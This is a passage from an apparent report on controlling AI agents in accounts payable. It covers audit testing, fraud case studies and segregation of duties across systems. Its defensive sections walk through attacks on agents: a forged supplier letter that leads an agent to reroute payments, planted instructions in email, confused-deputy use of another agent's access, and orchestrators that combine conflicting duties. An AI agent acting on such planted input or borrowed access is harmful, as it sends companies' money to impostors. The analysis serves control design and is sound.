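| Corrective | None listed | Escalation channel for disputes about routing |

These lists suit bookkeeping better than payments. Neither includes a cap on payments, a check of the payee's bank account or a procedure for recovering money. The autonomous-workflow controls mostly concern sending work to the right person, and their example is audit papers sent to a junior employee by mistake. COSO asks elsewhere for rollback plans and a log of corrective actions, but rolling back an agent's settings will not return a payment.

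The guidance also stresses that companies still need ordinary segregation of duties in ERP systems, but relies on existing texts to cover it. A company that applied only the AI guidance would miss some of the most basic controls on an agent's access.

COSO's most concrete example is an agent that reconciles accounts and posts the results. It may post automatically only if its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, along with enough context to decide. Changing the threshold requires a record of the evidence, approval from several people, and a check of a sample of later postings to confirm accuracy.

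The company has to validate the model's confidence scores by comparing them with the right answers before using them as a gate. Even a threshold at which 99.5% of matches are correct would leave 100 errors in 20,000 postings. An accountant can reverse 100 ledger entries, but 100 payments to the wrong suppliers are much harder to reverse, so a threshold that is good enough for posting may be far too loose for releasing payments.

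Under COSO's working definition, management relies on AI when the AI's output forms part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. If an agent matches entries to documents and a manager approves them after looking only at the agent's output, management is relying on the AI. The company then has to document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose any sample and resolved exceptions, and keep the evidence. The manager's approval is not enough by itself, because the manager's only evidence is the agent's output.

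The definition is less convincing on what counts as non-reliance. COSO says a company isn't relying on the agent if the agent suggests matches and a person redoes "all or a sample" of them. But if the person redoes 50 matches out of 1,000, the company still depends on the agent for the other 950, though the sample may justify that dependence.

### How an auditor tests an agent

Auditors first ask whether a control would work if people followed it, and then whether it works in practice. They can question staff, watch the work, inspect documents or repeat the control themselves. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from the least evidence to the most, and does not accept questioning alone as proof that a control is effective.

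This takes fairly little work when the rules are fixed. To test Fabrikam's 2% price tolerance, an auditor could submit one invoice at 41 against an order price of 40, which the system should stop, and another at 40.50, which it should pass. Provided the software and its settings stay the same, it will apply the same comparison to the next 50,000 invoices, so one test of each outcome can cover them all.

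AS 2201 lets auditors carry such a result into later years, a method it calls benchmarking. They must confirm that the automated control has not changed since the last test, and keep testing the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations. They must also consider the data and settings the control relies on. If someone raises Fabrikam's tolerance from 2% to 20%, the old test no longer shows that the control works, even though the program is the same.

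This method suits agents poorly because an agent can treat identical invoices differently. Testing can only estimate how often the agent is right, so the auditor needs to sample its decisions, much as they would a human reviewer's.

Changes to the model add a further difficulty. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software whose code the customer cannot alter. But the customer's inability to alter a model gives little assurance when it runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier can alter it. COSO gives an illustrative case in which a supplier's update made a tool worse at reading scanned contracts. Quarterly monitoring flagged the problem and the team restored the old version within 24 hours, but the fault could have gone unnoticed for up to three months before the check.

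A new prompt can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can. COSO therefore wants companies to control prompts and models like other system settings, with approvals and a version history. Without that history, an auditor may be unable to tell which version handled which payment, and a sample that mixes several versions may be weak evidence of how the current one behaves.

The date of a change also affects how much evidence the auditor has. If a company replaces its agent's model on 1 December and its financial year ends on 31 December, the auditor has one month of evidence about the new version. Under AS 2201, the auditor can give an opinion on year-end controls without testing the old version, but only if the new one has run long enough to test. An auditor who wants to rely on the control for the whole year, and so do less checking of the accounts themselves, needs evidence on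 both versions.

Many companies will buy the agent as a service. The company's auditor can then use a report by the supplier's auditor. A report that describes the supplier's controls without testing them is no evidence that they work. If the report covers the period to June and the company's year ends in December, the company's auditor has to ask what the supplier has changed since June.

AS 2201 also directs auditors to check whether "the person performing the control" has the necessary authority and competence. For an agent, the nearest equivalents are its permissions and its tested accuracy, along with a named employee who is responsible for both. COSO recommends such an owner for every generative AI tool.

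These difficulties apply when an agent performs the control, and are much smaller when an ordinary program limits what the agent can do. If the bank's software rejects any payment above $10,000, an auditor can test that limit as a fixed rule, even if the company changes the agent every week. If a second agent decides which payments look too large, the auditor has to sample that agent's decisions as well.

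## What do past frauds and payment errors show about each type?

Most evidence on how well controls work comes from frauds and errors that got past at least one of them. The largest collection is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers 2,402 cases of occupational fraud, in which people defraud the organisation they work for. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

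Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, while internal audit, the next most common source, exposed 15%. Reconciliation exposed only 5% and automated transaction monitoring 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees and almost a third from customers and suppliers.

The frauds that reconciliation exposed had run for a median of 8 months, and those that automated monitoring exposed for 7. Both are very slow for a company that hopes to get a payment back within days, but they are measured from the first theft, and many schemes involve a series of thefts. If a clerk pays a fake supplier $5,000 a month and the company finds out after 8 months, it may still be able to recover the latest payment, though probably not the first seven.

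Frauds detected within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.115 million for those that lasted more than five years. Overall, 56% of victims recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of the loss and 15% recovered all of it.

### Why the survey cannot rank the types

ACFE compares organisations that had a given control when the fraud occurred with those that did not. Each of the 18 controls in the survey was associated with a lower median loss. The table shows six of them.

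| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
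| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Dedicated fraud team | $100,000 | $125,000 | 11 months | 15 months |

These correlations don't prove that each control reduces losses. It seems unlikely, for example, that a code of conduct alone halves what employees steal. The more likely explanation is that organisations with a code also have better managers, more auditors and tighter controls on access to the bank account. Only 17% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees monitored their data proactively, compared with 58% of larger ones, so a comparison of monitored and unmonitored organisations is also partly a comparison of large and small ones.

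The survey also leaves out every fraud that a control stopped. Suppose two groups of companies each face 100 attempted frauds by employees, and each fraud would cost $100,000. The first group has a preventive control that stops 90 of the frauds but doesn't reduce the loss from the other ten. The second has a detective control that stops none but finds each fraud early enough to halve the loss. In a survey of discovered frauds, the median loss would be $100,000 with the preventive control and $50,000 with the detective one. The detective control would look twice as good, even though the second group lost $5 million in total and the first lost only $1 million.

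ACFE's sampling adds to the problem because the survey asked each examiner for only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The examiner also had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud, and frauds by outsiders acting alone were excluded. The list of 18 controls omits three-way matches, calls to confirm new bank details and payment caps, so the survey provides no direct evidence on the main preventive controls for supplier payments.

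ACFE also states that each further month a fraud goes undetected adds $9,400 to the loss. For most types of scheme, though, its monthly figure is the median loss divided by the median duration. That ratio does not show how much one more month would add, because a thief might take most of the money in the first week.

The examiners judged the main weakness to be a lack of controls in 33% of the frauds and an override of existing controls in 19%. They made these judgements in hindsight, but the findings are a reason to look at individual cases, where court and regulatory records often show how a particular control failed.

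### Deception: Google, Facebook and the false supplier

Evaldas Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia under the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Two US internet companies received emails that appeared to come from the manufacturer and directed them to send their payments to those accounts. The companies sent more than $120 million between 2013 and 2015, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (*Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*). Prosecutors did not name the victims, but Fortune (2017) identified them as Google and Facebook and reported that Quanta Computer of Taiwan had confirmed it was the manufacturer. CyberScoop puts the losses at $99 million for Facebook and $23 million for Google.

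The prosecutors' account doesn't describe the two companies' approval steps, but it shows that the companies owed the money for genuine goods and services, so a three-way match could have passed every payment. Bank reconciliation could also have missed the fraud, because the ledger and the bank statement would both show the right amount paid to a company with the right name. The real Quanta was better placed to notice because it wasn't being paid, so comparing the ledger with the supplier's own statement of account would have been a better detective control than comparing it with the bank statement.

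Banks also had a chance to stop the transfers, but Rimasauskas arranged for them to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters with false company stamps to justify the large sums. When a bank asks the account holder for proof, it relies on evidence from the person it has reason to suspect.

The scheme ran for about two years, and Rimasauskas quickly moved the money to other accounts in Europe and Hong Kong. Google and Facebook still said they had recovered most of it with help from law enforcement, according to Computing's *US court jails scammer who fleeced Facebook and Google out of $120m*. The judge ordered Rimasauskas to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. Companies can sometimes recover money after late detection, but few can count on an international investigation to help. More than half of the victims ACFE studied recovered nothing, even though they generally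 knew who had taken the money.

### Deception: the Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 hackers stole $81 million from the account of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. About a year earlier they had sent employees emails disguised as job applications, with links to malicious software. From there they reached the computers that the bank used for SWIFT, the messaging network for international transfers. On 4 February they sent 35 payment instructions, according to PCIJ (2020), a Philippine centre for investigative journalism. The instructions totalled nearly $1 billion and came from the bank's own system with valid credentials, so a check on the sender's identity could not expose them.

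Fortune (2016) reported that the New York Fed initially rejected all 35 of the hackers' transfer requests because they lacked required information. The hackers resubmitted them, and within hours the Fed had approved four, worth $81 million in total. The initial check was a hard block, but it tested only the requests' format, which a thief can correct as easily as an honest clerk or an agent can.

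A coincidence stopped most of the remaining payments. The hackers had addressed payments to a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, where somebody had opened accounts under false names in May 2015 and left them dormant. The Daily Star's *How NY Fed fumbled over BB fund heist* recounts that Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker under US sanctions, and that the match led the Fed to look more closely. The preventive control that worked was meant to catch sanctions violations rather than theft. If the branch had been on another street, the loss might have been several times larger.

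The Fed had also paid $20 million to an account in Sri Lanka. The receiving bank noticed a misspelling in the beneficiary's name and returned the money, according to American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says*.

Bangladesh Bank's detective control was a system that printed SWIFT messages and recorded them in a database, so staff could see what had gone out. The hackers' software deleted the records of the false instructions and interfered with the printing. The theft also took place just before the Friday and Saturday weekend, when few people were at work. The bank did not detect the theft until two days later, American Banker reported, although the Fed had sent two messages on 4 February about "doubtful" payment instructions.

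On Saturday 6 February an official found that the SWIFT terminal was not responding. According to Insurance Journal (2016), which drew on the bank's complaint to the police, the team restarted the terminal by 12.30 p.m. and printed the messages by hand. They found that the Fed had queried 46 payment orders, more than the 35 instructions PCIJ reports, perhaps because the Fed queried some of them again after resubmission. The team found no confirmation in their own system that the money had left the account.

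The hackers were able to tamper with the confirmations because the bank produced and stored them on the same system that sent the payments. They could not alter the Fed's records in New York, and the Fed's messages revealed the theft. A company that lets an agent both send payments and write the log of them has the same weakness. A daily statement sent directly from the company's bank to someone outside the payments team would be much harder to tamper with.

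Detecting the theft took two days, which was fast by the standards of ACFE's survey but too slow to recover most of the money. The thieves moved the $81 million through more bank accounts, a remittance business and casinos, and a public holiday in the Philippines delayed the attempt to stop them. Only about $18 million had been recovered by 2018.

The legal cases over the theft have lasted for years. Bangladesh Bank (2019) sued the Philippine bank RCBC, a remittance company and casino operators in US federal court. A later suit in the Supreme Court of the State of New York, *Bangladesh Bank vs. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation*, had reached its 57th motion and was still before the court in 2026. In Bangladesh, investigators in the criminal case missed the deadline for their report for the hundredth time in November, according to the news site bdnews24.com (2026).

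### Deception: the Arup video call

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, supposedly from the firm's UK-based chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam until a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues appeared to take part. Hong Kong police later said that everyone else on the call was an AI-generated fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts. It took about a week, and a call to head office, to discover the fraud.

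Arup confirmed in May 2024 that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, but it has not published an account of its approval steps, so it is unclear whether a second approver was involved or what limits applied to the transfers. The employee did try to verify the request, but on a call that the fraudsters had arranged. Head office exposed the fraud straight away when the employee contacted it independently, so contacting it a week earlier would have been a good preventive control.

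An agent would repeat this error if it verified a change of bank details by replying to the email that requested the change. It should use a phone number or address already on record, and it should not be able to change that record.

### Mistakes that passed approval

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead it sent almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, and paid off the principal of a loan not due until 2023. In its 2021 decision, the federal court in New York that tried the case explained how this happened.

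The loan software required staff to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal account by filling in three fields. The employee who prepared the payment filled in only one, believing that was enough. The two people who reviewed it, including a senior manager at Citibank, misunderstood the software in the same way, so they approved the payment.

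The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue, but didn't show the amount. The same warning would have appeared if the form had been filled in correctly, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, so it gave the staff no reason to stop. Comparing the outgoing total with the expected $7.8 million would have shown that the payment was more than 100 times too large.

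Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million. The trial court ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it, because Revlon owed them the money and they had not known of the mistake. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, reasoning that the loan was not yet due and that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment. Citibank needed more than two years to win the right to the remaining money, even though it had detected the error within a day. Unlike most companies that have paid $5,000 to the wrong supplier, it had a strong claim and the means to pursue it through two courts.

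Citigroup, the bank's parent, had another costly mistake on 2 May 2022. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed that figure into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls combined hard blocks with soft warnings, according to 2024 decisions by two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority. The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm after the trader overrode a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first few were visible without scrolling.

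The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order, but the rest was still over 3,000 times the intended amount. No hard block applied to the size of the whole basket. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed and cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. Staff who monitored trades had been slow to escalate the alerts. The regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

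The slow release of the order limited the damage more than the warnings did. A company can get the same benefit by holding large or unusual payments for a few hours before release. During the hold, a check that would otherwise be detective can still stop the payment.

Citigroup's largest error by face value cost it nothing. In April 2024 the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. An employee entered the payment on a rarely used back-up screen whose amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, and did not delete them. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the entry posted, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later.

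Citigroup told the newspaper that its detective controls had found the error promptly and that other preventive controls would have stopped the money from leaving. That is plausible, since no bank could pay out $81 trillion, but it is less reassuring about smaller sums. An $80,000 error might take longer to show up in the balances, and a payment limit might let it through. Detection was enough here because both sides of the entry were in Citigroup's own ledger. In the Revlon case, the bank found the error within a day but still did not have control of the money.

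### Errors at machine speed

Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. In its 2013 order against the firm, the SEC traced the loss to a software update. A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders but missed the eighth, where a long-disused function remained. Nobody checked the installation. When the market opened, new orders activated the old function on that server, which kept sending orders to the market because it didn't register that the customers' orders had already been filled.

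Knight's system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. The firm lost roughly $10 million a minute, so people had very little time to work out what was happening.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the disused function. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Someone who understood the message would have had an hour or more before trading began, and might have prevented the whole loss. An alert is hardly a control unless someone has the job of reading it and the authority to stop the system.

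Knight's technicians made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, so the old function began to run on those servers too. A corrective control for automated payments should therefore stop the payments before anyone diagnoses the fault.

Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up. The limit could have contained the loss, but Knight had not connected it to any software that could block new orders. A screen showed the positions growing, but noticing the problem depended on an employee watching the screen and understanding the figures.

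The SEC had already adopted a rule against this in 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to run automatic checks before an order goes out. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look like duplicates or seem to have the wrong price or size. The broker must keep direct control of these checks, so customers generally cannot loosen them. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

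The rule does not cover companies that pay suppliers, but most of it would suit an agent that releases payments. A cap on each payment would have done little at Knight, where the damage came from many small trades. An agent that pays a $5,000 invoice 200 times loses $1 million without breaching a $10,000 limit. Preventing that requires a limit on the total paid over an hour or a day, together with a search for duplicates.

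### What carries over to agents

ACFE's figures describe people who steal on purpose, and an agent has no personal reason to do so. In 84% of the cases, the fraudster had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means (39%). An agent will not show these signs, or others such as irritability or refusing to take a holiday. However, an employee who controls an agent's instructions can still have a motive, and may find it easier to blame the software.

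Tips are harder to replace. Employees supplied 55% of them, and if agents do more of the work, fewer employees will see the invoices. Suppliers can still complain about missing payments. But if an agent reads the payables mailbox, it may be the same agent that sent the money to the wrong account, and it may reply that the invoice is already paid. These complaints should therefore go to a person.

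Surprise audits can find thefts, and the prospect of one also discourages employees from stealing. There is no good evidence that this prospect deters a payments agent, so a company should rely on audits of an agent only to find errors. Job rotation may also lose some of its value with agents, because a new clerk may notice what the last one missed, but a second copy of the same model is likely to read an ambiguous invoice the same way as the first.

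The deception cases apply almost unchanged to agents, because they depended on false information arriving through an ordinary channel. An agent may be better than a tired clerk at spotting a misspelt domain name, but it can also read instructions that a clerk would never see. It may then make the same mistake with every supplier email that uses the trick.

AI agents can also repeat the mistakes people make when approving payments. Citibank's three reviewers shared a false belief about three fields on a screen, and three agents built on the same model could easily share one too. An additional reviewer helps more if it has different information from the others or tends to make different mistakes. At Citibank, a simple program that compared the payment with the expected amount could have caught the error.

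## Which duties may one agent hold?

An agent can draft almost any document in the payment process, but it should not be able to complete two steps that together could send money to the wrong place. The most dangerous pair is changing a supplier's bank details and releasing payments. ERP systems separate such steps through logins and permissions, which work on agents too. But a company can easily give an agent too many permissions without noticing, because no single system shows everything the agent can do.

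In computer security, the idea of dividing control between parties dates from the 1970s, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, compared a lock that opens with one key to a lock that needs two. If different parties hold the two keys, a single accident, lie or dishonest employee isn't enough to open the lock. The parties can be people, organisations or programs, so a person doesn't always have to hold the second key to a payment.

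Clark and Wilson applied the idea to business records in 1987. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, summarises Clark and Wilson's argument, which starts from the fact that a computer usually can't observe the outside world. It can check that an invoice agrees with an order, but not that two computers are in Fabrikam's warehouse. Companies therefore have different people order the goods, record the delivery and authorise the payment. If one agent supplies all three records, they may agree even if the computers never arrived.

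### How ERP systems separate duties

According to Microsoft's *Describe security capabilities in finance and operations apps*, a privilege in an ERP system allows a single action, such as cancelling a payment, and a duty groups related privileges. Administrators assign duties to roles, and roles to users.

The company also needs a table of conflicting duties. SAP's *Building a Rule Set* gives the example of a user who can maintain vendor master data and start payment runs. SAP Press explains that this user can invent a supplier and pay it.

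One line in the table can become many software rules, because there are several ways to carry out each duty. In one SAP example, a conflict between three functions with 21, 46 and 34 actions produces 98,532 rules across three versions of SAP's software. Li and colleagues proved that checking whether a set of role rules achieves the intended separation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, although existing solvers often work well in practice.

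The software checks the conflict table when somebody changes access. Microsoft's system does not allow conflicting duties in one role. If an administrator gives a user two conflicting roles, the system shows an error, but the administrator can override it. Microsoft's *Set up segregation of duties* describes an older product that has no conflict rules by default. Creating a rule in that product does not trigger a check of the access people already have.

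A conflict table lists prohibitions, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing what a user is allowed to do. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, so somebody complains, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps for years. For example, the check will miss a new tool that nobody has added to the conflict table. A company should therefore start an agent with no permissions, grant only those its task needs, and use the conflict table to check the result.

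Under control AC-5 in the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency, an organisation documents the duties that need separating and sets access rights to match. Control AC-6 limits access to what a task requires, and applies to users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent fairly well. AC-5 mentions only individuals and roles, so a company has to decide for itself whether to treat an agent as one of these.

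### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation of duties prevents anyone from holding both permissions in a conflicting pair, while dynamic separation lets someone hold both but not use both on the same transaction. A product that advertises "separation of duties" might offer either. Simon and Zurko found no single accepted meaning of the term in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (1997).

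In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland argued that static separation was too rigid for real offices. For example, when invoices pile up, a purchasing officer with nothing else to do helps enter them, which is fine as long as that officer doesn't verify the same invoices.

In one design, each invoice carries a label with a space for every step. When Anna enters Contoso's invoice, the system writes her name in the first space and blocks her from verifying or approving it. If somebody changes the invoice in a way that affects earlier steps, the system can clear the spaces for those steps so that people have to repeat the steps. This would be useful with agents, because an agent that altered an approved payment would also cancel the approval.

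Static separation can fail when permissions change over time. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. An employee would normally have to change jobs for this to happen, but an agent whose permissions change with each task could go through the same sequence many times a day.

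The US standard for role-based access does not close this gap. Its "dynamic" rule stops a user from activating two conflicting roles at the same time, but Bob never does that. In *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, Chadwick, Xu and colleagues give the example of a tax refund, where the clerk who prepares the cheque must not issue it. If the clerk logs out and comes back the next day, the system needs a history of the refund to stop them from issuing the cheque.

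Dynamic separation has another weakness with agents, because it tells users apart by name. If one copy of an agent enters an invoice and another approves it, they count as two users, even though both may have the same instructions and may have read the same forged letter. Access rules should therefore treat copies with the same instructions and tools as one party.

Static separation is the better default for agents. The main argument for dynamic separation was that employees need to cover for each other, but a company can usually set up another agent with different permissions easily. The company should still keep a history of each transaction to catch sequences like Bob's.

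### Pairs to keep apart

The table lists pairs of duties that one agent should not hold together. Here, a credit note is a document that reduces what a customer owes, and a journal entry is a direct posting to the ledger.

| Duties | What the agent could do with both |
|---|---|
| Supplier creation and invoice approval | Approve a bill from a supplier that does not exist |
| Supplier creation and payment release | Pay a supplier that does not exist |
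| Bank-detail changes and invoice approval | Clear a genuine invoice for payment to an impostor's account |
| Bank-detail changes and payment release | Send a real supplier's money to an impostor |
| Purchase orders and goods receipts | Supply two of the three documents in the match for goods that never came |
| Purchase orders and invoice approval | Raise the order price until an inflated invoice matches |
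| Purchase orders and payment release | Buy and pay for something the company does not need |
| Goods receipts and invoice approval | Record a delivery to clear a blocked invoice |
| Goods receipts and payment release | Record a false delivery and pay for it |
| Invoice approval and payment release | Pay a false bill before anyone else sees it |
| Credit notes and payment release | Credit a customer who is owed nothing and pay out the refund |
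| Credit notes and reconciliation | Explain away a missing receipt with a credit that nobody agreed |
| Journal entries and payment release | Make a wrong payment and book it where nobody looks |
| Journal entries and reconciliation | Post an entry that makes a difference disappear |
| Payment release and reconciliation | Mark its own wrong payment as correct |

One agent can hold some duties together, such as creating suppliers and changing their bank details. The second permission adds little power, because an agent that creates suppliers already enters their account numbers. Both permissions are risky for an agent that reads outside mail, though, and a person should confirm each new supplier and each change to bank details.

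The rule on invoice approval and payment release still lets Fabrikam pay matched invoices of up to $10,000 automatically. An ordinary program matches and approves each invoice, and the agent only releases the payment. This works as long as the agent cannot edit the order, the goods receipt or the price tolerance.

A company could therefore use one agent for purchase orders, another for invoices, a third to release payments within a fixed policy and a fourth for reconciliation. Warehouse staff would still record deliveries, and a person would still change bank details.

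### A forged letter

Suppose Fabrikam instead has one agent that reads supplier mail, updates the vendor master and releases payments. A letter arrives on Contoso's letterhead with a new account number.

1. The agent believes the letter and replaces the account number in the vendor master.
2. Contoso's genuine invoice for $5,000 passes the three-way match, which doesn't look at bank accounts.
3. The payment run copies the new account number from the vendor master.
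4. The agent compares the payment with the vendor master, finds that they agree, and releases the money to the impostor.

Fabrikam could resolve the conflict in the table by removing either permission, but only removing the agent's permission to change bank details blocks this attack. The agent can then only pass the letter on, and payments keep going to the old account until someone calls Contoso on a number already on file to confirm the change. If Fabrikam instead moves payment release to Maria in the treasury department, she will probably release the payment, because she sees a genuine invoice, the right amount and an account number that matches the vendor master.

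The choice matters because segregation of duties works best against a dishonest employee, who would need Maria's help to commit fraud. An impostor who has fooled the agent can succeed as long as Maria trusts the vendor master file.

Uniqus Consultech also recommends that the login that processes invoices have no write access to the vendor master, and warns about indirect ways to change it. At Fabrikam, for example, the agent could ask another agent to make the change. Fabrikam should also stop the agent from editing the account number during the payment run or making one-off payments to accounts outside the vendor master. The person who calls Contoso needs to see the letter itself, because an agent's note that "the supplier has confirmed the change" may be based only on the letter.

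### How separation is lost between systems

A company can have a good conflict table and still lose separation, even though the settings in each system look correct.

Sharing a service account, which is a login for software rather than a person, can easily give one agent duties that were meant to be separate. If the invoice agent, the supplier agent and the payment program all use the same account, that account needs the permissions of all three. Each program is assigned a separate job, but any of them can do the others' work, and the log records everything under one name.

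An agent can also use the permissions of the employee it is working for. Suppose Anna maintains supplier records, Ben releases payments, and both use the same agent. The agent could change a supplier's account number under Anna's login, then release the payment under Ben's. The ERP system would record two people, although one agent did both tasks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related problem, the confused deputy, in which one agent gains a privilege by using another agent's access.

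The third problem is an orchestrating program, which divides a job among several agents and passes their results along. If the invoice agent and the payment agent both do whatever the orchestrator tells them, the orchestrator in effect holds both duties. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, describe a technology company where agents in four systems closed sales, booked revenue, bought outside services and updated commissions. Every access review passed, but after nine months an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the company's margin on the deal.

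Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which advises companies on such problems, and they don't name the company in their case, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. Poor segregation of duties also may not have caused the loss, because four employees in four departments could have made the same mistake if nobody compared commissions with margins.

An agent's permissions may be split across email, the ERP system and the bank's portal. The ERP administrator sees only that the agent can change vendors' bank details, and the bank portal's administrator sees only a login that can release money, so neither knows that the same agent can do both. NIST warns under AC-5 that violations can span systems. SAP's access software can check for conflicts across systems, but the company has to record that the two logins belong to the same agent. The review should also cover email, because an agent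 that can read and answer a manager's mail may be able to reply to a message asking whether a payment is genuine.

### Identities, credentials and transaction identifiers

If each agent has its own login, the company can apply the conflict table to that agent and trace what it did. The login should record both the agent and the user it is working for. When an orchestrator directs the agents, separate logins help only if the orchestrator can't use them itself. In *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that two software components shown separately on a diagram are securely separate only if they also have different credentials and privileges and do not fail together.

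A short-lived credential expires after a task or a few minutes. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes three layers for deciding what it should allow. The agent's role sets an upper limit, a classifier narrows this to what the current task needs, and fixed rules remove dangerous combinations of permissions. The fixed rules are the most important layer for payments, because a forged letter might cause the classifier to treat new bank details as necessary for the task. The paper's dataset consists of 600 synthetic office tasks, so it provides little evidence of how often the design would fail in a live finance department.

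A company can also keep the credential away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a design in which a separate program holds the credential. The user approves a standard description of the operation, and the program carries out only that operation. An agent with approval to pay Contoso $5,000 could not use that approval to pay someone else, and it would have no bank password to leak.

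Short-lived credentials do not solve Bob's problem, because an agent can still receive two conflicting permissions one after the other. The system needs a record of what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang describe a design that keeps a session history and rejects forbidden combinations, but this is guaranteed to work only if the system handles requests one at a time. If an agent asks to change an account and release a payment at the same moment, the system might check each request against a history that doesn't yet contain the other.

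Agents that create other agents are even harder to track. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reports that OAuth 2.0 and SAML, two widely used login standards, have no built-in support for passing authority through several parties, so a company can't assume that a sub-agent's login will show who originally requested the work.

An end-to-end transaction identifier is a number that stays with a purchase from the first request to the bank payment. In Chadwick and colleagues' design, every access request identifies the business process it belongs to, so the software can check what the same user did earlier, even in another session. The ERP system should issue the number, because an agent that could start a new one could avoid checks against its earlier actions.

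Giving each purchase its own number would still not catch the forged letter, because a change of bank details doesn't belong to any particular purchase. The rule has to apply to the supplier, so that an agent that has changed Contoso's bank details must not release any payment to Contoso for, say, the next 90 days. Chadwick and colleagues' rules allow this because they can apply to a single process or to all processes over a period.

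The table shows how far each measure helps.

| How separation is lost | Separate identities | Short-lived credentials | Transaction identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Show which agent acted and allow narrower permissions | Limit how long a misused login works | Link the steps, but not to a particular agent |
| Borrowed permissions | Record the agent as well as the user | Stop the agent from keeping Anna's access while it works for Ben | Show that one agent took both steps, if the log names it |
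| Orchestrating program | Help only if the orchestrator cannot use the other logins | Limit each agent to its current task | Let software check the whole chain |
| Email, ERP and bank portal | Allow the company to list all of an agent's access | Help only in systems that support them | Connect records that the systems keep separately |

### Who may change the agent

Anyone who can change an agent's prompt, model or thresholds can change what it recommends, so that person should not approve its output. Suppose a manager at Fabrikam adds a line to the prompt saying that invoices from a certain consultancy need no further checks. The agent then recommends paying those invoices, and the manager approves them. The log contains both a recommendation and an approval, but the manager controlled both.

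Changing a threshold can have the same effect. If the agent sends invoices above $1,000 to a reviewer and the manager raises the threshold to $10,000, Contoso's $5,000 invoice no longer reaches the reviewer. Uniqus Consultech recommends that one person write such changes and another approve them. COSO's AI guidance calls for more than one approver. The agent should not be able to edit its own prompt or thresholds.

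Software teams already have a similar rule. *G.3.2 Separation of duties* in P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply chains, gives the example of stopping contract developers from deploying their own code to production. NIST similarly separates the people who administer access from those who administer audits.

Earlier research on finance bots, such as Eulerich, Gruene and Wood's 2024 study, dealt with programs that followed fixed rules. Whoever could edit the rules controlled the result there too, but a reviewer could read the rules and work out which permissions the bot would use. An agent may use a permission that nobody expected it to need, so giving it unneeded access is riskier than it was with a bot.

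### When there are too few people

A small company with only an owner and one bookkeeper can't divide nine duties among nine people, and strict separation rules may make matters worse. Nash and Poland give the example of a lunch break when only one authorised person is in the office. If the system blocks that person from continuing, staff will borrow each other's passwords, and the record will no longer reliably show who did what.

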